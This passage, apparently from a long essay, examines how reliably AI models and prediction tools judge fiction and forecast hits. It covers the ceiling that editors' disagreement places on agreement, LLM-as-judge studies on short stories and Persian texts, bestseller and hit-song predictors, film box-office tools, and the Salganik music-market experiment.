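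Trained readers also agreed with each other far more than general readers did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the quality of the prompted models' work, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. At 0.08, two general readers would pick the same excerpt from a pair only about 55% of the time. General readers as a group clearly preferred the AI's work, but one reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's.

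The readers were comparing different texts after fine-tuning, so the reversal does not necessarily show that expert judgement is unreliable. Before fine-tuning, trained readers tended to reject the excerpts that the detector Pangram rated as most machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés, and Pangram then flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts, down from 97%. The trained readers seem to have disliked certain features of machine prose, and to have stopped objecting once those features were gone. Editors who have unknowingly bought machine-written stories may have been judging in the same way.

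The result for the fine-tuned model is limited evidence about the slush pile. It rests on 30 AI excerpts, and the trained readers' 58% could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 63%. The model had learned from an author's entire work, while the human writers had 20 samples. None of those writers was writing a story of their own or had to make an ending work.

### The ceiling on agreement

Disagreement among editors limits how closely a machine can agree with any one of them, and a short derivation shows by how much. An editor's score for a story, X, is the sum of a part T that reflects the story's standing among editors generally and a part E that is peculiar to her reading. The machine's score, Y, is the sum of corresponding parts U and F. The editor's reliability, r_X, is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, and the machine's, r_Y, is the variance of U divided by the variance of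 Y.

Assume that E and F are unrelated to each other and to T and U. Then X and Y can vary together only through T and U, so the covariance of X and Y equals the covariance of T and U. Dividing by the standard deviations of X and Y gives:

correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, U) × √(r_X × r_Y)

The correlation between T and U can't exceed 1, so the correlation between the two sets of scores can't exceed √(r_X × r_Y). If the editor's reliability is 0.5 and the machine is perfectly consistent, the limit is √0.5, or about 0.71. Much the same limit applies to rank correlations.

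Given the single-expert figures above, the best possible machine would correlate at about 0.74 with one writer judging stories and 0.58 with one poet judging poems. If a seller reports a correlation of 0.6 with a single editor, that may be close to the maximum. The same correlation with the average of ten editors would be mediocre, because that average has a reliability of about 0.91, which puts the ceiling at 0.95. Anyone who quotes an agreement figure should therefore say how many people produced the human scores.

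The ceiling also undermines the popular practice of comparing a machine's agreement with editors to the editors' agreement with each other. If two editors' ratings each have a reliability of 0.5, they will correlate at 0.5, while a consistent machine's ratings could correlate with either editor's at up to 0.71. A machine can therefore agree with an editor more closely than her colleague does just by being more consistent than the colleague, even if its taste is no better.

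We can use the same assumptions to estimate how many good stories a human first reader loses. If scores follow a bell curve and the good stories are the top 2% in the general opinion of editors, a reader with a reliability of 0.5 who passes a quarter of the pile, as the Bombay magazine's first round does, will let through about 92% of the good stories. A reader with a reliability of 0.33, like that of a single poet, will let through about 80%. But if the reader with a reliability of 0.5 has to pick the top 2% alone in one round, she will find only about a third of them. One person's reading is therefore adequate for a generous first cut but not for a final choice, which supports the magazine's practice of bringing in more readers as the list shrinks. If 0.5 is the right figure for professional submissions, a machine would have to lose fewer than about 8% of the good stories to improve on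 the first reader.

### Error and taste

The derivation treats everything peculiar to one editor's reading as noise, but some of it is taste. If Tanuj Solanki rejects an odd, dense story because he read it after ten weak ones, he might accept it on another day, so his rejection is noise. If he rejects it every time because he dislikes dense stories, while a colleague accepts it every time, their tastes differ. Both cases lower the agreement between editors, and the poem and story studies can't separate them because they recorded only one score per judge for each work.

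A magazine could separate an editor's lasting taste from random day-to-day variation by slipping some old manuscripts back into her pile months later, provided that she doesn't remember them. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of the variance in her scores reflects opinion she shares with other editors, 30% her own lasting taste and 20% day-to-day variation. Her scores will correlate at 0.5 with a colleague's and at 0.8 with her own earlier scores for the same manuscripts. A model that captures only the shared opinion can reach a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with her scores, but one trained on her past decisions can also learn her taste and reach √0.8, or 0.89. An editor should therefore measure her own consistency before she decides how good a personalised model could be.

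Differences between groups are easier to diagnose. The averages of the ten poets and the 106 students had reliabilities of 0.83 and about 0.94, so if both groups had shared the same standard, their averages could have correlated at up to 0.88. The actual correlation was 0.22, which means the students consistently liked different poems from the poets. For stories, the maximum was about 0.92 and the actual correlation was 0.71, so the two groups' standards were much closer.

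Kaufman and colleagues compare this to the difference between the Academy Awards, which rely on experts, and the People's Choice Awards. They suggest that a studio forecasting ticket sales may do better to ask novices. A literary magazine has reason to prefer experts, because it offers its readers an editor's taste.

Error is worth reducing where that is easy, and editors can do it by reading fewer stories at a sitting, varying the order or adding a second reader. Differences of taste need more care, because averaging scores hides them along with the error. Suppose four editors give one story 10, 10, 2 and 2, and another 7, 7, 6 and 6. The averages are 6 and 6.5, so the magazine prints the second story, though no editor loved it. If the first story's low scores came from tired readers, the magazine has lost a good story by accident. If they came from lasting differences of taste, its subscribers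 probably differ in the same way, and about half of them might have loved the rejected story. A rule that lets any editor champion one story an issue would protect such work.

Differences of taste between publishers also give a book more than one chance, since only one editor needs to want it. Douglas Stuart's *Shuggie Bain* won the Booker Prize after 32 American and 12 British publishers had rejected it, according to The Booker Prizes' *The Booker Prize nominated books that were rejected by publishers*. Some of those publishers may have misread the novel, and others may have understood it but not wanted it.

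## How closely model verdicts match those of readers and experts

Researchers test whether an automated judge agrees with people by giving it works that people have already rated and comparing the verdicts. Published results range from no agreement to agreement on nine out of ten pairs of texts. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, but much of it depends on which texts the researchers chose and whose ratings they used.

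### A hundred human stories and a hundred from AI

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) makes an unusually detailed comparison. The study took 100 stories at random from a collection posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users write short fiction in response to a premise. Five AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) then each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words, using 100 other premises from the forum.

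People and a model marked the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including originality, surprise, elaboration (richness of detail) and overall creativity. Neither was told who wrote each story. The human raters were 115 volunteers, ranging from professors to people outside universities, who supplied 441 sets of marks, or about 2.2 per story. The model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers asked it about each quality in a fresh conversation, so that a high mark for fluency wouldn't affect the mark for originality, and repeated the whole process to get three runs.

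The table gives average marks for three of the qualities. Its last column shows how closely the model's ranking of the human-written stories matched the readers' ranking.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Model, human stories | Model, AI stories | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
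| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |

The study measures rank correlation with Kendall's tau, which is the number of story pairs that both judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The researchers used a version that also adjusts for ties. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.23 means the model and the readers ordered about six in ten pairs the same way, compared with five in ten expected by chance. For surprise, their agreement was no better than chance.

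Readers' scores for the two groups of stories differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and readers scored the AI stories higher on both. The model scored the AI stories higher on all 11. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, so an editor couldn't use its creativity scores to rank those stories.

The instructions may have led the model to give higher marks. They told it to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, and most competent stories contain clear evidence of some imagination. The readers' scale ran from poor to excellent, which encourages harsher marking.

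The readers and the model also seem to have judged creativity by different criteria. The readers' marks for creativity correlated mainly with their marks for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The model's correlated most strongly with its marks for elaboration and not at all with its marks for surprise.

The researchers found a similar mismatch when they looked at perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. The automated judge tended to give lower marks for originality and novelty to stories with higher perplexity, meaning those with less predictable wording. Readers also had a slight preference for predictable prose, but it was much weaker than the judge's.

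### Picking one story out of a hundred

Suppose an editor asks the model for the most creative of 100 human-written stories. If the model's and readers' marks jointly follow a bell curve, the Kendall's tau of 0.23 converts to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35, through r = sin(πτ/2). A judge that reproduced the readers' marks exactly would pick the story they rated highest, which for 100 independent draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A judge with correlation r picks a story that averages r × 2.5, or about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. A story at that level would rank about 19th out of 100. The model's pick also has roughly one chance in six of being worse than the average story.

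Even 0.9 is too high for this judge, because the calculation assumes that its marks produce a single winner. The human stories averaged 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, so all 100 together lost only about 10 points. Even if the researchers averaged the three runs, so that a story could lose as little as a third of a point, about 70 stories must have tied on a perfect 5. An editor who picked at random from those 70 would, on average, get a story only about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. Asking the model to compare stories in pairs might recover some of the difference.

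The model's marks would be a little more useful for rejecting stories than for choosing one. If 30 stories fell below the tie, readers would rate them on average about 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. Rejecting them all would filter for quality only mildly and would discard some stories that readers liked.

Noise in the readers' marks, on the other hand, limits how closely any judge can match them. If these volunteers agreed with each other only as well as the students who rated short stories for Kaufman, Baer and Cole, no judge could have correlated with their averages at more than about 0.44, and 0.35 would be a respectable result. Noise would explain the low figure for surprise only if the readers' marks for surprise were almost entirely random.

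Tutone and colleagues conclude that automated judging without human involvement is "fundamentally unreliable" for assessing creativity. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it tested one open model, Llama, with one set of instructions, on 200 very short stories. They chose Llama so that others could repeat the work, and they acknowledge that commercial models often agree slightly more with people.

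The raters' language is another limitation. Native Italian speakers made up 91% of the raters, and they could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so some raters may have read those only in machine translation. That could have narrowed the difference they saw between the two groups of stories.

### Why other tests give higher figures

Three other teams asked judges to choose between two texts, and in some conditions their judges did much better.

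For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) also used WritingPrompts, pairing stories by forum users and counting the one with more upvotes as the better of the two. They assembled 2,480 pairs. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, two-thirds in English and one-third in Chinese. They removed texts with factual errors or serious grammatical errors, and 11 trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with writing backgrounds score AI-written texts from 1 to 5, then checked whether GPT-5.2 preferred the same text in each pair.

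The table shows how often each judge sided with the people. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues: Reddit stories | Best off-the-shelf model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| | Best reward models trained on Reddit votes | 78% |
| Ying and colleagues: AI texts without obvious errors | 14 off-the-shelf models, average | 54% |
| | Best reward model, English only | 82% |
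| Feng and colleagues: AI texts | GPT-5.2 with a reference text | 88–92% |
| | GPT-5.2 without one | 56–72% |

The higher figures are partly because the researchers left out close comparisons. Fein and colleagues dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%, and Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if its scores differed by at least one point and two of three annotators agreed which text was better.

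Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how far apart the stories are. If readers' marks put two stories d standard deviations apart, a judge whose marks correlate with readers' at r picks the better one with probability Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²))), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. At r = 0.35, the judge is right 53% of the time when the stories are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, 70% at two standard deviations, and 79% at three. A seller could therefore test a judge no better than the one in the Tutone study on easy pairs and advertise agreement above 70%. That figure would overstate the judge's accuracy on an editor's shortlist, where most pairs are hard.

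Wide gaps can't be the whole explanation, because the 14 off-the-shelf models in *Beyond Correctness* also had clear gaps to work with and still averaged close to chance. Ying and colleagues think models are better at spotting errors than at recognising style or imagination, so removing the errors removed what the models relied on. If that is right, a model is more likely to judge correctly when manuscripts are clearly unready, and so full of errors, than when they are competent. But Fein and colleagues read 50 of their own pairs and found that bad grammar and incoherence didn't generally mark the losing stories, and Claude still reached 73% on their test. Stories by human amateurs may vary more, in ways a model can detect, than stories AI models write to the same brief.

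Agreement also varied widely by genre and language around the 54% average. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poems and 35% of English scripts. Thirteen of the 14 models scored below half on English scripts, so they tended to prefer the script the annotators liked less. The percentages imply only about 23 pairs of scripts, so this result may be specific to those pairs. On fiction, which has many more pairs, the 14 models averaged about 53% in English and 66% in Chinese.

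### Votes, training and reference texts

LitBench compares model verdicts with readers' upvotes. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, so one reader's quirks matter less than in the Tutone study. But upvotes also depend on things other than quality. Stories posted early have longer to collect them, so the researchers used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. Longer stories had won 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length gave no advantage.

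This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on the 43,827 cleaned pairs did better than versions trained on several hundred thousand or a million rougher ones. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the control for posting time and at 70% without the control for length, in which case the model mostly chose the longer story. A magazine that trained a judge on its own past decisions would face similar problems, because those decisions also reflect the story's length, the issue's theme and how full the issue already was.

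Reddit voters also differ from editors in taste. Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. In some of the candidate instructions they wrote for the off-the-shelf judges, they asked which story would get more upvotes. An agreement of 73% therefore shows that a model can predict Reddit voters' preferences fairly well, which is useful to a publisher whose readers have similar tastes.

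Training on human choices raised agreement to 78%, using models far smaller than Claude. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar material. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers then compared the two, choosing the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. That is a modest preference for two stories at opposite ends of a ranking of 64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same stories. Both models had done considerably better on stories by people, which matters because slush piles now contain both human and AI writing.

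The 82% in *Beyond Correctness* also needs careful reading, because it comes from a single reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing. The same model scored 73% in Chinese. Two related models scored between 50% and 63%, and the average for all three across both languages is about 65%. Four reward models of the more common kind, which produce only a number, averaged 53%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning accounts for the higher scores, but in the LitBench experiments, reward models that reasoned first did worse than those that didn't. Training evidently affects how well a judge performs, but the two studies disagree on which method works.

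The highest agreement figures depend on giving the judge a reference text. Feng and colleagues took professional writing and worked out assignments that could have produced it. They gave these assignments to AI models, then had GPT-5.2 mark the results using a rubric and the original text. For complete pieces written from a short brief, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human annotators on 92% of pairs. Agreement fell to 56% when the original was removed and to 72% when only the rubric was removed, so the original contributed more than the rubric.

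A first reader has no such text to compare with an unsolicited story, because the writer decided what to write. The experiment is more relevant to commissioned work, where a publisher wants something close to existing writing, such as a new instalment in a series with a fixed style. For unsolicited submissions, the 56% figure is more informative, though the texts included reports and contracts as well as fiction.

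Short creativity tests are narrower still. One example is the Alternative Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies as evidence of language models' promise for scoring creativity, including on tasks like this one. An answer may be only a few words long, and many people have answered the same question, so a scorer can do well by separating common answers from rare ones, but a rare premise doesn't make a story good in the same way.

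### When experts do the marking

An earlier study, *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), used judges much more like a magazine's editors. Ten creative writers assessed 48 stories, some by professional authors and others by AI, using 14 yes-or-no tests of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The AI stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories. When language models applied the same tests, none of their assessments correlated positively with the writers'.

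A difference that large should have made agreement easy, so the failure is stronger evidence against the models as judges than a weak correlation on similar stories would be. But the models were from 2023, so the result is limited evidence about later ones.

Readers in the Tutone study, by contrast, saw little difference between human and AI stories. This is compatible with the earlier result because the human stories came from forum users instead of professional authors, most raters were not experts, and the AI models were at least two years newer. A publisher can't tell from the two studies which of these changes mattered most. She can conclude, though, that validating an AI judge against general readers doesn't establish that it agrees with editors, whose preferences can differ sharply from the public's.

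### Other languages and other wordings

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on literary writing in Persian. The 200 texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5, were very short, often a single sentence about a subject such as love or despair. Five people rated each text from 1 to 3 on six qualities.

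On the human-written texts, the average rank correlation between a model and the readers was 0.40 for originality, 0.34 for creativity, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness (aesthetic appeal). On the AI-written texts, it was still 0.40 for originality but fell to 0.20 for creativity and 0.09 for emotion. These are Spearman correlations, which are usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same data. Of the six criteria, attractiveness is probably the closest to what an editor means by liking a piece. Disagreement among the five readers may explain part of its low correlation, since people are likely to differ more about appeal than about detail.

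The researchers tried several popular ways to improve agreement. They gave models sample texts with human marks, combined the votes of three models, and had models debate their marks, but none of these consistently helped. Showing a model a reference text didn't help either, because the model's verdicts depended heavily on which text the researchers picked. Unlike the references in the *RAVEL* experiment, these texts weren't professional answers to the same assignment.

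A simple program counted the different words in each text, leaving out common ones such as "the", and its counts correlated at 0.67 with readers' marks for elaboration. On the human-written texts, it beat Claude, the strongest judge overall. In texts this short, more words nearly always mean more detail, so the method probably wouldn't work as well on stories. But elaboration was also the quality on which Llama agreed best with readers in the Tutone study. A seller who reports high agreement on a quality like elaboration may be measuring something that requires no taste.

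Modarres and colleagues also measured how much verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions. When they paraphrased their questions without changing the criteria, Claude's new marks for the same texts correlated with its old ones at only 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration. DeepSeek-V3's marks for originality were more stable, at 0.64. Lu and colleagues ran the same evaluation three times with the same judge and found only 40% consistency. Editors' verdicts vary too, but a calculation that assumes a machine is perfectly consistent will overestimate how well it can agree with anyone.

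A publisher can reduce the variation between runs by running the judge many times and averaging the results, which is much cheaper than hiring more readers. Variation between wordings is harder to reduce, because averaging over several versions of a question only helps if they are all reasonable ways of asking it.

The setup can change which group of works a judge prefers. Llama had favoured AI stories, but when Lu and colleagues used an AI judge to mark film plots for background, logic, development and originality, the human-written plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and the AI-written ones 2.02. However, the researchers had labelled the human plots as the creative ones from the start, and people who checked a sample of pairs from the study agreed with such labels only 73% of the time.

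The same researchers also had the AI judge score papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted and papers it had rejected. They matched the two groups for soundness and presentation, so the main remaining difference was how new the ideas were. The accepted papers averaged 2.84 and the rejected ones 2.85.

### Newer models and longer stories

The newest judge in these studies is GPT-5.2, from late 2025, so they don't show how well models released in 2026 judge fiction. Models have improved quickly at other tasks, and newer ones may not repeat the failures found in 2023 or 2025.

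The evidence on whether better models make better judges is mixed. In the LitBench comparison, a small Llama model reached 58% agreement and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73%, which suggests that general ability helps. In *Beyond Correctness*, OpenAI's o3, a model built for difficult reasoning, agreed with the annotators on 48% of English pairs, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 57.5%. Ying and colleagues found almost no relation in that test between a model's reasoning ability and its accuracy. In the Persian study, GPT-5 was one of the newest models tested, but it wasn't the best judge of originality, creativity, fluency or elaboration in the human-written texts.

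Another gap in the evidence is longer stories. The LitBench stories average 550 words, and the AI stories in the Tutone study have at most 500. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 longer pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Their median length is about 2,200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or perhaps 1,600 English words, which is still below the Bombay magazine's minimum. A longer story gives a judge more material but is also harder to judge, because an ending can change the value of a scene several thousand words earlier.

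## Predicting bestsellers, hit songs and successful films

Some researchers and companies train a model to predict something countable, such as sales, streams or box-office revenue, instead of human judgements of quality. They collect past successes and failures, use a program to find the features that separate them, and test the program on works they kept out of its training. This test is essential because a program with enough features can memorise the works it was trained on.

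### The Bestseller Code

The best-known attempt to predict bestselling fiction is *The Bestseller Code* (2016), by Jodie Archer, who had worked in publishing, and Matthew Jockers, who had co-founded Stanford's Literary Lab. The Steve Laube Agency, which represents authors, reports that they studied about 5,000 books, including just over 500 New York Times bestsellers, though The Bookseller gives a total of 20,000 novels. According to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Supercomputer helps crack the code for bestselling books*, a supercomputer extracted about 28,000 features from each novel, covering word choice, sentence construction, topic, plot and pacing. About 2,800 of these features helped to distinguish bestsellers from other novels.

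Archer and Jockers claim that the program is right 80 to 90% of the time. They tested it on balanced sets, in which half the novels are bestsellers. This is a sensible test of whether a program has learned anything, because one that rejects every novel scores only 50%. But bestsellers make up far less than half of the manuscripts publishers receive.

Suppose 1 novel in 50 is a bestseller and the tool is right about 80% of the bestsellers and 80% of the others. Out of 1,000 novels, it correctly picks 16 of the 20 bestsellers but wrongly picks 196 of the 980 others, so only about 8% of its 212 picks are bestsellers. Doctors have the same problem with tests for rare diseases, as Downey explains in *Fairness and Fallacy*. The table shows this share for different piles of novels.

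| Bestsellers in the pile | Tool right 80% of the time | Tool right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test) | 80% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 78% |
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 40% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.8% | 6% |

An eight percent success rate is still four times better than picking at random, and a publisher who makes many small investments might pay for such predictions. But an editor who expected every pick to sell would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

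The figure in the 97% column comes from a library catalogue's description of Archer and Jockers's book, which credits the algorithm with "97% certainty" about whether a manuscript is likely to reach number one. If that means 97 out of 100 picks succeed, the claim goes far beyond what the tests showed. With one bestseller in 50 novels, a tool that caught 80% of the bestsellers could reach that success rate only by wrongly picking about one in 2,000 of the other novels, instead of one in five.

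The program also had an easier job than a first reader, because the books it compared had presumably all found publishers. A buyer should also ask whether the same authors appear in the training and test sets. If they do, the program could score well by recognising a popular novelist's style, which wouldn't help it judge newcomers.

The program ranked *The Circle* by Dave Eggers as the most typical bestseller of the past 30 years. Colyard pointed out in *This Algorithm Claims To Pick Bestselling Novels* that the book had under-performed. One odd pick doesn't refute the program, but it shows that a high score means a book has the usual features of bestsellers, regardless of how many copies it sold.

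Independent work on older fiction is less encouraging. In *Using Full-Text Content to Characterize and Identify Best Seller Books*, da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish books on the Publishers Weekly bestseller lists from others published between 1895 and 1924. They concluded that highly accurate prediction is not feasible from the text alone. Archer and Jockers used different methods and studied a different period, so both results may be right.

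A book's success is easier to predict once people have started reading it. *Analyzing Social Book Reading Behavior on Goodreads* (2018) distinguished Amazon bestsellers from other books with 88.7% accuracy on a balanced set, according to a passage quoted by Best Practice AI, a collection of business case studies. The predictions used readers' activity in the month after publication on Goodreads, a site where people log and review books, so an editor deciding whether to accept a manuscript would not have this data.

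### Twenty-four songs

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023) reported 97% accuracy using the heart rates of 33 people. The volunteers wore heart sensors while listening to 24 recent songs chosen by a streaming service, including 13 hits with over 700,000 streams each and 11 flops. A commercial platform converted the readings into a score called immersion, which is supposed to reflect attention and emotion.

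The volunteers' ratings of songs they hadn't heard before did not help predict which were hits. On a ten-point scale, the hits averaged 4.49 and the flops 4.48. Immersion differed slightly, at 4.17 for hits and 4.10 for flops. A standard statistical model using immersion and a related measure correctly identified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops.

To get the 97% figure, the researchers generated 10,000 synthetic data points with the same statistical patterns as the real ones, because 24 songs are too few for machine learning. They trained a model on half of these points and tested it on the other half. Both halves derive from the same 24 songs, so the model wasn't tested on new music. Nearly all the weight in the final model went to a method that classifies a song by finding the three most similar examples in its training data, which means it only had to match each test example to similar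 ones generated from the same songs.

The model also classified 23 of the 24 real songs correctly, but its training data was generated from those same songs. A fairer test would be to train the model on synthetic data generated from 23 songs, predict the missing one, and repeat this for all 24. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside songs to check against and that the model might have overfitted, meaning it learned quirks of its data. The paper's listed affiliations include Immersion Neuroscience, the company behind the measuring platform.

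The researchers cite an estimate that fewer than 4% of new songs become hits. At a 4% hit rate, only about 7% of the standard model's predicted hits would become hits. The figure for the machine-learning model would be about 63%, but only if its accuracy held up on unfamiliar songs.

### Tools for film studios

Film studios were forecasting revenue long before they used AI, and documents that hackers leaked from Sony a decade ago show how inaccurate its forecasts were. Follows compared 35 of them with the actual box office in *How accurate are the numbers studios use to greenlight films?* The typical miss was 43% of the forecast, and only seven forecasts were within 20%. Sony expected $75 million from *The Brothers Grimsby*, which earned $6.9 million, and $65 million from *American Hustle*, which earned $150 million. Executives also adjusted the inputs until a film they wanted looked profitable.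 An AI tool could improve on these forecasts without being very accurate.

ScriptBook, a startup, sold a service that read a screenplay in about five minutes and forecast its audience and box office. Its founder, Nadira Azermai, claimed that the tool had retroactively flagged 22 of the 32 films that lost money for Sony between 2015 and 2017, according to The Star's *Artificial Intelligence could one day determine which films get made* (2018). Sony released 62 films in that period, and the claim leaves out how many of the other 30 the tool also flagged. If it flagged 21 of them, it did no better than chance.

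ScriptBook also claims that 84% of the scripts its tool would approve succeed, and Best Practice AI repeats this figure. It can't be true of the Sony films. The tool missed 10 of the loss-makers, so even if it approved all 30 of the other films, only 30 of its 40 approvals, or 75%, would have succeeded. The 84% must come from a different set of films, and a buyer would need to know whether the tool had trained on them.

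Cinelytic, a rival, forecasts revenue for studios. After Warner Bros. signed up in 2020, *No, A.I. isn't deciding which movies to green-light* (Reilly, 2020) disputed some headlines' claims that AI would replace artists. Cinelytic says its annual forecasts of total box office in the US and Canada have been 94 to 96% accurate for three years running (Advanced Television, *Forecast*, 2026). But errors on individual films partly cancel out in a total. The 2025 total was also only 1% higher than 2024's, so repeating the 2024 figure would have been about 99% accurate, compared with 94% for Cinelytic's forecast.

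In April 2026, The Cinelytic Group (2026) claimed over 88% accuracy in forecasting individual films from the earliest stages of development. Its announcement doesn't explain how it calculated that figure. If it means that forecasts typically miss by 12%, the tool is far more accurate than Sony's forecasters were, which is a reason to test it independently. The model also uses budget, genre, cast, franchise and the size of the release, which may predict revenue well but are weak evidence of whether the script is good.

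Quilty, which launched in early 2026, scores scripts from 0 to 100 for story, commercial viability, cultural resonance and practicality. Quilty (2026) advertises the scores as a common language for "merit-based greenlight decisions". TheWrap's *We Tried Quilty, the AI Tool That Analyzes Scripts* describes reporters' tests of the tool on four produced screenplays.

| Film | Quilty score | Box office |
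|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | 71 | $2.3 million |
| *Barbie* | 70 | $1.44 billion |
| *Sinners* | 69 | $369 million |
| *Die Hard* | 63 | over $140 million |

Four scripts are far too few to measure accuracy, and the reporters chose *Christy* because it had flopped. The tool also assumed that each film would come out in 2027 or 2028, which hurt *Die Hard*'s score. Still, it gave nearly the same overall score to *Christy*, which lost money, and *Barbie*, which earned over a billion dollars. On commercial viability alone, it scored *Christy* higher, at 61 to *Barbie*'s 57.

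Despite these doubts, Quilty made its first deal with a production company, Giovanni Entertainment, in June 2026, according to Bolies (2026) in *AI Script-Analysis Start-Up Quilty Strikes Preferred-Look Deal With Giovanni Entertainment*.

An average accuracy figure can also hide the mistakes that cost a studio most. Using data on 49,834 films, Follows (2026) found in *How to make money in film when nobody can predict a hit* that the top 1% of films take 31% of all box office. Vault, an earlier forecasting company, told Fortune (2017) that about 75% of its predictions were "pretty close", but it had missed the surprise success of *Get Out*. A studio that rejects one film like that can lose more than it saves by avoiding several ordinary flops.

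### The same songs, different hits

Better data and models would improve these tools, but a 2006 experiment suggests there is a limit. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers measured each song's quality by that group's downloads, since nobody in it could copy anyone else.

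The other participants could also see how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned them to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. Every world had the same songs and the same kinds of listener, so any difference in a song's success between worlds had to be due to chance, which listeners could amplify by copying each other.

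Hits were bigger in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects grew when the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

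A toy model shows how copying can produce this. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The shares eventually settle, but a song's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. In half of these markets, one song ends up with more than three-quarters of the downloads, and nobody could predict which one by studying the songs. Real listeners copy each other less than this, so quality still has some effect on which songs succeed.

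Predictions of success have a ceiling like the one on agreement between editors. Suppose songs' success in one world correlates at 0.5 with their success in another. Even if a judge knew exactly how well each song does on average, their predictions couldn't correlate with the results in a single world at more than √0.5, or about 0.71. Salganik and colleagues conclude that the limits on prediction hold "irrespective of how much skill or information one has", which applies as much to a model as to a record executive.

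"Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market" (2006) says social influence is likely to be much stronger in real markets, which have marketing campaigns and critics, than it was on the experiment's music website. That should make success depend even less on the work itself. However, a studio knows its marketing budget in advance, so a forecast that includes the budget may do better than one based on the script alone.

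Screening can still be useful. Rejecting only the weakest of the 48 songs would have lost very few hits, but the experiment suggests that nobody can reliably pick the winner from the good ones.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity rankings, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. If a publisher gives its biggest campaigns to the books that a model scores highest, those books will probably sell better, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

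### Success is not quality

The music experiment could separate quality from luck, at least if quality means what people choose on their own, because it had an independent group and eight worlds to compare. Sales records cover only one world, so a model trained on them can't distinguish the features that made books appealing from those that lucky winners happened to share. It learns to measure how closely a new work resembles past successes, which doesn't tell an editor which story is best.

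Resemblance to earlier films doesn't even reliably predict earnings. In autumn 2026, *Digger*, starring Tom Cruise, took only $8 million in its opening weekend in the US and Canada. Follows quotes a report in the trade publication Deadline that studio executives had used a system that compared the film with earlier ones, and that this justified a $125 million budget because of Cruise and the director, Alejandro G. Iñárritu. Three weeks before the film opened, one of those executives, Michael De Luca, had said of predictive research that "half the time the audience doesn't know they want it until they see it". *Digger* may still be a good film, but its box office will lead the next model to give similar scripts lower scores.

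## Whether models favour machine-written work

A language model that screens unsolicited submissions may score the machine-written stories unfairly high. But some AI stories are better than some human ones, and it is correct to rank those higher.

### Telling bias from good judgment

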